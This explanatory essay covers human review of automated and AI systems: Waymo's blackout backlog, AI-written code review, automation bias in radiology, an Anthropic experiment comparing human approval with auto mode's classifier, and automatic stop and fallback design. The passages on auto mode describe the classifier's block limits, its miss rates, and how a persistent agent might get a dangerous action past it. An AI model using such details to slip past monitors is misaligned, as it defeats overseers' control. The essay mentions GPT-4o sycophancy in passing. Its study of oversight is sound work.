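On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and slow answers sometimes added to the congestion.

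Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above their usual level, and about 55 minutes later the company suspended its service.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), wrongly give 1,593 as the number of cars. As The Voice of San Francisco points out, some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says that not all of the stops were at dark signals.

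Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously. The median network delay each way is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, far less than the length of a two-minute stop.

Waymo does not publish how long an answer takes. At 30 seconds each, 70 assistants could answer 140 requests a minute. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had required one answer, the work would have totaled 58 hours, enough to keep five or six assistants busy from noon to 11 p.m. The total number of crossings therefore doesn't explain the backlog. The requests may have come in a short peak, the answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or few assistants may have been free. If all 829 cars had asked at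 once, the last would have waited about six minutes, even with all 70 assistants available.

Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, because the normal workload is secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven autonomous vehicle companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

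Waiting also made the problem worse because a stationary car can block the cars behind it. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing a street may then require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

The power cut also overloaded Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called it 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, says that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

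Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should shorten the detection delay. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars that receive this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals.

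Marking the region replaces many nearly identical questions with one decision, so it probably does more to prevent a backlog than a modest increase in staff. It also removes a check on individual crossings, so the company depends more on the cars handling dark signals correctly by themselves. Waymo told the city that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that the company's representative could not say how many people it had added.

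### Code review at a software company

A gradual rise in volume can overload reviewers as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

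By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of new pull requests, and their volume was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025. The number of people acting as reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each had roughly doubled. The company kept up mainly by shifting review to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
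| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, people could review a smaller percentage of pull requests and still review more of them. If the percentages and the volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled, and the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large.

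People's capacity for detailed review seems to have changed little. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The company's records don't show whether reviewers who approved without commenting had read the pull request carefully or not at all.

Detailed review also slowed down. Before the rise in volume, nine out of ten pull requests that received a commented human review were merged within about 63 hours of the first draft. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same figure for all pull requests peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, but He et al. attribute the recovery to changes bypassing detailed human review rather than to faster reviewing.

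The researchers found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were generally busier after merging AI-written code, but not disproportionately busy fixing bugs. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, a change the researchers consider essentially flat.

These measures could miss a good deal of damage. They don't count service failures or unfixed bugs, and they don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain. A stable merge rate is also weak evidence of quality when the checks before merging have become more lenient. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes, which weakens the comparison between AI-written and other code. He and colleagues say they "cannot rule out quality costs".

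The results could mean that the skipped human reviews would have caught few serious errors, that the automated reviewers caught just as many, or that the consequences take longer to appear. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. It provides much stronger evidence that human review failed to keep pace than that the company could safely do without it.

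### Where human speed is enough

Human review of every case works when there are few cases and each can wait. Kennesaw State University's *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (2021), an opinion piece by Bill Franks, gives the example of a doctor who confirms a suspected cancer before surgery. If a hospital's software flagged 200 scans a day and each took three minutes to check, two doctors could share the ten hours of work. The decision to operate can usually wait until they have finished. Franks contrasts this with driving, where a person can't approve every use of the brakes. He also notes that some fast decisions, such as which offer to show on a website, hardly need a human check because mistakes do so little harm.

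Even within one business, a delay can matter more for some orders than for others. A shop that posts its parcels in the morning can hold a suspicious order overnight with almost no harm, but a customer who has bought a film to watch that evening will notice a delay of a few minutes. Holding a case is also not always the safe choice, as the stationary cars in San Francisco showed.

People can also make the decisions that apply to a fast system as a whole, such as approving a new version, changing the threshold for blocking payments or declaring a power cut, because there are far fewer of them. Franks recommends that people monitor overall performance and have a switch to turn the system off, instead of approving each decision. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions, and the difficulty of hiring suitable staff among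 its general challenges.

How long a person can spend on such a decision depends on how much harm accumulates in the meantime. An engineer who spends a day deciding whether to release a new version delays an improvement but exposes nobody to a new fault. If the same engineer spends ten minutes deciding whether to withdraw a version that is producing five harmful outputs a second, it will produce another 3,000 in that time.

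## When people do review an output, how often do they catch the error?

Even reviewers who have enough time miss errors, and in some experiments they miss most of them. Three causes are vigilance decrement, automation bias and approval fatigue.

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called vigilance decrement. When almost nothing happens on a screen, their attention drifts, and they may not realise it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research from 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't watch such a screen effectively for more than about half an hour. People searching for disease also miss more of it as it becomes rarer, according to Dr. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Someone who has found nothing in the last 500 cases expects nothing in the next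 one and is likely to stop searching sooner.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines automation bias as people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated decision-making systems. A suggestion gives reviewers an answer before they have looked for themselves, and accepting it takes less effort than checking it. The bias can make them act on a false alarm, or overlook a problem because the software didn't report it.

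Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Reading a request takes a few seconds and rarely reveals a problem. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for a dangerous action and a programmer receives 100 requests a day. A programmer who reads every request will find a dangerous one about once every 100 working days. On the other days, approving without reading has the same result and is faster, so it becomes a habit.

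### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but much of her argument applies to any automated system that a person supervises. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators to do the tasks nobody could automate and to check that the automation works.

People are particularly bad at watching for rare faults because they can't stay alert. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer can also decide faster than an operator and consider more factors, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem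 acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" if the designers chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, since the operator must use that same judgement to decide which of its decisions to accept.

Taking over from the computer is also difficult, because skills deteriorate without practice and a good decision depends on knowing what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to a sudden alarm hasn't had that preparation, even though an emergency usually demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

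In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that later led to accidents and persist today. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the field's habit of treating the variability of human performance purely as a liability, and argues that few common safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. This is compatible with Bainbridge's view, because she criticises the job that designers give people rather than the people. But she gives no figures for how many errors reviewers miss.

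### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists catch such errors in breast screening. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

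| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, even a very experienced radiologist, from the best group, would get barely more ratings right than the software alone. Out of 40 suggestions, the radiologist would correct between five and six of the 12 wrong ones but replace about five of the 28 right ones with a wrong rating. That makes 28.5 correct ratings, compared with 28 for someone who accepted every suggestion and 24.7 for an inexperienced radiologist.

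The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The AI's 30% error rate is also high. A better system would make fewer wrong suggestions, but radiologists might trust it more.

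*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it at least six weeks later. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong, including 14 in which it had missed a cancer. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the AI but only 39% (five or six) with it.

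Eye tracking showed that the readers fixed their gaze less often on these cases when they had the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the misses to this drop. However, a 6% drop seems too small to explain such a large loss. Readers may also have looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless when the AI hadn't marked it.

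Surprisingly, readers correctly cleared more of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious when they used the AI (a median of 39%) than when they read alone (21%). This complicates the main result, because readers who had simply become more reluctant to send women for further tests would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy cases. The study can't rule out such a general shift because the order of the two rounds was fixed. But referrals for further tests fell more for the cancers the AI missed (32 percentage points) than for its false alarms (18 points), which suggests that the AI's failure to mark those cancers also had an effect of its own.

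The researchers advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also warn that this shouldn't lead to more marks on the screen. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

AI errors tend to mislead experienced reviewers less, but how much less varies between studies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of ratings, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the figure stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that AI errors don't affect experts,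 and the mammography studies suggest that they do.

### When AI still helps overall

A tool can make people worse at catching its errors and still improve their results. Suppose that AI support costs readers 32 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of cancers they find) on the cancers the AI misses. If the AI misses a share e of all cancers, the gain that readers need on the remaining cancers to break even is

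32 × e / (1 − e).

If the AI misses 10% of cancers, readers need to gain 3.6 points on the cancers it catches to offset their losses on those it misses. The required gain rises to 17 points if the AI misses 35%, as in the deliberately difficult set used by Taib and colleagues. These figures are consistent with a study announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), in which AI made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer.

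Reviewers can also trust software too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists used a tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. Access to its predictions did not improve their results on average, partly because they often overruled its confident predictions. Warning such reviewers to be more sceptical would probably make this worse.

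*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial with better results. General cardiologists using a language model usually identified its hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Many were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. A doctor can check such a claim against the patient's record, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggestion has to reinterpret an ambiguous image.

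### Decisions with no single right answer

Some outputs contain no clear error to catch, and here people seem to defer even more. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms with the help of Claude Code. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That is the result to expect if they deferred on 72% of decisions and made up their own minds on the rest:

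0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that accepting a sound argument does not mean giving up one's own judgement. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts supported expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. The trial therefore can't show how many errors the analysts would have missed, but it does suggest that asking reviewers how independently they decided is a poor way to find out.

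### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment that compared people to auto mode, a feature in which a model decides whether an agent's actions may run. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

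Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people stopped six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

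| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or auto mode could stop a command, together they would catch

137 + 800 + 6 = 943,

or 89.6%. Adding a person to auto mode raises the total by only six, while adding auto mode to a person raises it by 800.

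The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that got past the classifier were evidently harder for people to catch too.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue within a session could explain this decline but not most of the misses, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the planted prompt. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50.

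### How far the result applies

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it published the results a week before it began to make auto mode the default. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which offers some protection, but the company chose the test and decided what to report. For example, it gives no false positive rate for this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. An earlier version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so auto mode is clearly more selective than that. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people can't reliably approve one action after another, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

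The testers had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. TecnoAndroid also describes a set of experiments with 3,132 people that offers indirect evidence on incentives. When an AI gave participants deliberately wrong hints on hard questions, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Small payments are not the same as responsibility for a working system. But people would have to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode, and higher stakes alone seem unlikely to achieve that.

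Real users also have an advantage over the testers because they know what they asked for. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests depended on whether the user had consented, which a user who reads the request can often tell immediately. The commands in the August study were dangerous regardless of the task, so people had little opportunity to use this knowledge.

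The average catch rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but because each tester saw only one planted command, it doesn't show how much testers differ. One tester in seven might read everything and catch nearly every dangerous command, or every tester might read about one prompt in seven. A company could select careful reviewers only in the first case. Planting several commands per tester would have distinguished the two cases, although testers might have become suspicious after the first command.

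The experiment also tested people who had to approve a long series of mostly routine actions. It is strong evidence against relying on that arrangement, but much weaker evidence about how well a person reviews a few selected actions a day.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

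This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety software flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 were seriously harmful. If the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% and 2.4% of the flagged sessions would be seriously harmful, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not publish the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes. The result is consistent with the experiment but would not be convincing on its own.

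### What users approve and reject

Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were harmful.

Users' settings provide better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. A system that requests approval too often can therefore end up with less human review than one that rarely requests it.

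The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, 13 times their rejection rate for single actions. A plan is a decision about the whole task, and users can compare it with what they wanted. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure is better evidence that people engage with plans than that they catch the mistakes in them.

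As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to supervising the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to around 9%. They interrupt most often to add technical context or a correction. This suggests that they are still paying attention, though some harmful actions finish before anyone can interrupt them.

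Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It described the March version of auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding, but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him and reads each review before it goes out.

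### What helps reviewers pay attention

There is much more evidence that reviewers miss errors than evidence about what would help. A common proposal is to plant test cases among the real ones, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. If people miss more when targets are rare, making targets more common should help. With one planted command per 100 prompts, the programmer who receives 100 prompts a day would see a dangerous command every day instead of every 100 days.

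The drawback is that 99% of the dangerous commands the programmer saw would then be fake, so reviewing them might come to seem like a game. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers straight after each test that the case was planted could reduce that problem. The idea is plausible but needs a controlled trial with people who review AI outputs.

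There is somewhat better evidence for giving reviewers fewer, larger decisions. Users' engagement with plans and the decline in the testers' performance after 50 prompts both suggest that this would help. Removing routine cases also makes errors more common among those that remain, but only a drastic reduction makes much difference. In breast screening, where about 0.4% of women have cancer, Wolfe calculates that removing half of the cases would raise the rate only to 0.8%. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a person sees only the actions that auto mode blocks, the earlier estimate implies that about 2% of those will be dangerous, which is 200 times the original rate. However, the person would never see the dangerous actions that auto mode allows, and a reviewer who only approves a plan can't catch an agent that later departs from it.

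Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. This should prevent the AI's suggestion from replacing their own search of the image, but the trial with analysts suggests that people can still change their minds afterwards. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. An organisation that adopts Pesapane's rule could record the first judgement and ask for a reason whenever the reviewer changes it.

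Warnings and explanations have not reliably helped people catch errors. In one study of chest X-rays cited by *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A prompt that reads "this will permanently delete 2,000 customer records" may therefore get more attention than one that shows only the command, provided software other than the agent determines the consequences.

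## What should a system do on its own when a monitor raises an alarm?

Suppose an alarm shows that the payment system has started letting through many fraudulent payments, and the engineer on duty needs 15 minutes to find out why. At 1,000 payments a second, another 900,000 payments will arrive in that time. Someone has to decide in advance what the software does with them, and one option is to leave the system running.

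### From one blocked payment to a full stop

The table lists seven automatic responses in rough order of severity.

| Response | Example in the payment system | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block one output | Refuse the suspicious payment | An honest customer may be turned away |
| Retry | Run the model again | Delay and extra load |
| Fall back | Replace the model with a fixed rule | Less accurate decisions |
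| Slow traffic | Accept half as many payments a second | Some customers wait or leave |
| Pause | Hold new payments until a person decides | A growing backlog |
| Roll back | Return to last week's model | No help if the fault has another cause |
| Shut down | Refuse all payments | All sales stop |

A retry helps when the failure has a temporary cause, such as a lost connection. But running the model twice would exceed the payment system's limit of 200 ms. Retries can also make an overload worse. If customers' software repeats each failed request up to three times, a service that fails every request will receive four times its normal load. Engineers therefore limit the number of retries and make the software wait longer before each one.

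A fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. If the lookup of past cards is broken, a rule that uses the number of past cards won't work either. A rule based only on the payment amount would still work, for example by letting through payments under €50 and sending larger ones for extra security checks. Engineers need to measure beforehand how much fraud such a rule lets through, because they won't have time during an incident.

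Slowing traffic reduces the harm proportionally. If the system handles half as many payments per second, half as many harmful ones go through before someone fixes the fault.

A pause keeps unfinished work so it can resume later. This suits a single agent well, and OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session until the user has looked at it. For the payment system, a 15-minute pause would leave 900,000 customers waiting, which is hardly better than a shutdown. So the order of severity in the table depends on the system.

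A rollback works only if the fault came with the new version. If criminals have changed their methods, for example, the previous version will be just as wrong. A shutdown is the only response that requires no diagnosis, because it works whatever the cause.

### How auto mode handles a blocked action

Claude Code's auto mode shows how a system can start with a mild response and move to a stronger one. When the classifier blocks an action, the tool call returns the refusal and the reason for it, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent then continues without waiting for a person.

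In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode stops the agent and calls the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total in one session. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, there is nobody to call, so auto mode ends the process.

Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would need about 5,000 actions on average to get 20 mistaken refusals, so a harmless session of 500 actions should rarely reach that limit. Three mistaken refusals in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but they probably cluster, because an agent often tries something similar after a refusal.

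The limits offer less protection against an agent that keeps attempting a dangerous action. Calling a person after three refusals stops the agent from trying indefinitely, but a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions may let one through within a few attempts.

The response is milder when a subagent hands back its work. If the classifier finds a problem in the subagent's actions at that point, it adds a warning to the results instead of discarding them. The actions have already happened, and discarding the results would not undo them.

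### Releasing a new version in stages

A new version is a common source of faults, and engineers can prepare for it because they know when it will arrive. In a canary release, named after the birds that miners used to detect gas, they expose a small share of traffic to the new version before the rest. For the payment system, this might work as follows:

1. Engineers keep the old version running and send 1% of payments, chosen at random, to the new one.
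2. Software compares the two versions' error rates, response times and shares of blocked payments over the same period. A busy evening or a holiday affects both groups equally, so it shouldn't cause a false alarm.
3. If the differences stay within set limits for an hour, the software raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, and repeats the comparison each time.
4. If a difference exceeds its limit, the software sends all payments back to the old version and notifies an engineer.

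A canary release mainly reduces the harm done after detection. Suppose the new version doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%, and the operator again accepts one false alarm per million seconds. If the canary gets 1% of traffic, or ten payments a second, the delay formula given earlier implies that the monitor needs about 4,100 verdicts to detect the change. This takes seven minutes and allows about 41 extra errors. After a full release, the monitor would raise the alarm within about five seconds, after 53 extra errors, so the harm before the alarm is similar. But each minute between the alarm and the rollback adds six extra errors in the canary release and 600 in the full one.

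The early stages of a release must also last longer than it takes to notice a fault. The GPT-4o update reached every user the day after its release began, but OpenAI took about three days to detect the sycophancy. A slower release would have helped only if someone had been measuring sycophancy or reading complaints from the first users.

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, uses a system called Gandalf to decide whether a release may continue. Microsoft describes it as a "global" watchdog that works alongside pre-release tests, a safe deployment policy and a local watchdog. The global view is useful because a change in one service can break another that depends on it, while the changed service looks healthy.

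When signs of a fault appear, Gandalf compares their time and location with all the releases in progress. A ranking algorithm picks the release most likely to have caused them, and a classifier judges whether the impact is serious enough to stop it. *Gandalf* (2020) reports results from more than 18 months in production:

| Type of release | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Data plane (software that runs customers' work) | 92.4% | 100% |
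| Control plane (software that manages resources) | 94.9% | 99.8% |

At these rates, about one alarm in 13 on the data plane was false, and one in 20 on the control plane. A false alarm does little harm, because stopping a release only delays an improvement while the old version keeps working. The figures come from Gandalf's developers, who explain the 100% recall by saying that bad releases caused no high-impact outages in Azure's computing service. Smaller faults may have gone unnoticed.

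Gandalf handles releases of all kinds of cloud software, and companies use similar methods for machine learning. The ride-hailing company Uber runs more than 400 machine-learning applications, which together make over 15 million predictions a second at peak. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a system that automatically restores the last good version when the error rate, response time or processor use crosses a threshold. Those thresholds would not detect a model that quickly returns plausible but wrong predictions, so a release also needs checks on the predictions.

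When one code change affects many services, it can be deployed to the least important ones first. Uber ranks its services from tier 0, the most critical, to tier 5. Automatic deployment to tier 4 begins only after a set share of tier 5 services have received the change successfully, and the same rule applies to each more critical tier.

Checking a staged release continuously also increases the risk of false alarms. An early version of one of Uber's statistical tests would have triggered an alarm for just over 30% of harmless releases, because it treated sessions as independent even when they came from the same user. After engineers corrected for this, the false positive rate fell to 5%.

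### When to act without waiting for a person

A simple rule can help designers choose between stopping the system at once and waiting for a person. Let q be the chance that the alarm is real, h the harm per minute, T the extra minutes of waiting and C the cost of a needless stop. If the alarm is real, waiting allows h × T of extra harm. If it is false, stopping costs C. The system should therefore act at once if

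q × h × T > (1 − q) × C.

Suppose that one alarm in five is real, a real fault causes $2,000 of harm a minute, and a needless stop costs $5,000. The expected cost of stopping is 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000. If a person needs 15 minutes to respond, the expected harm from waiting is 0.2 × $2,000 × 15 = $6,000, so the system should stop. If a person needs only five minutes, the expected harm is $2,000, so the system should wait. The expected cost and harm are equal at ten minutes.

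An alarm can therefore justify a stop even if it is probably false. But the less reliable the alarm is, the less harm a needless response must do. At q = 2%, roughly the share of correct blocks in the earlier estimate for auto mode, the harm from waiting must be at least 49 times the harm from a needless response. Making an agent retry an action may meet that condition, but shutting a system down rarely does.

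Comparing a full stop with doing nothing also leaves out better options. Suppose the company could instead halve the traffic, which would prevent 50% of the harm, or switch to a fallback rule that prevents 80%. The costs of these responses are illustrative:

| Response | Cost if needless | Expected gain, 5-minute wait | Expected gain, 15-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | $5,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 |
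| Half the traffic | $1,000 | $200 | $2,200 |
| Fallback rule | $500 | $1,200 | $4,400 |

The fallback is the best choice in both cases, even though a 15-minute wait would also justify a full stop. Building a good fallback may therefore help more than refining the threshold for a shutdown.

The basic rule assumes that the harm per minute is constant, that a stop ends the harm immediately, and that the person will make the right decision on arrival. The evidence on human reviewers gives some reason to doubt the last assumption.

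Another assumption is that a needless stop has a fixed cost. If a stop instead loses c dollars of business for every minute it lasts, whether or not the alarm is real, the waiting time drops out and the rule becomes

q × h > c.

In the example, the harm from waiting averages 0.2 × $2,000 = $400 a minute. If stopping lost $500 of business a minute, the system should wait for the person rather than stop, however long the person took.

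The value of q may also be little more than a guess. If two of the last ten alarms were real, the best estimate of q is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. With a 15-minute wait, the system should act if q is above 14%, so ten past alarms are too few to show whether it should act. It is hardest to estimate q for rare alarms, which may be the most important ones.

### Permanent harm and dangerous stops

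Some faults can cause irreversible losses. Suppose each minute of a real fault also brings a 1% chance of permanently losing data worth $500,000. Over five minutes, that adds about 5% × $500,000 = $25,000 to the expected harm of a real fault, or $5,000 after multiplying by q. The expected cost of waiting rises from $2,000 to $7,000, so the system should now stop on its own even if a person could respond in five minutes.

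When an alarm concerns a single irreversible action, holding that action is usually enough. If an agent is about to delete a database worth $100,000 and there is a 2% chance that the deletion is a mistake, letting it proceed has an expected cost of $2,000, while asking the user first takes a few minutes. But expected cost is an average, which is a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt a company. Designers may then prefer a fixed limit that software enforces regardless of the estimated probabilities.

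Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. Suppose a needless stop by a driverless car on a fast road has an expected cost of $100,000 because another car may hit it. The right-hand side of the rule rises to $80,000, far more than the $6,000 on the left. Even this overstates the case for stopping, because the rule ignores that a stopped car is just as likely to be hit when the alarm is real. A better response might be to slow down and leave the road at the next safe place. A cautious stop can also obstruct other people, including ambulance crews, as happened when Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco.

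### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of an automated order router. The router followed fixed instructions and used no machine learning, but the case shows what can happen when a fast system has no automatic stop. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

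Knight had installed new code on the router's servers in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with this flag, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

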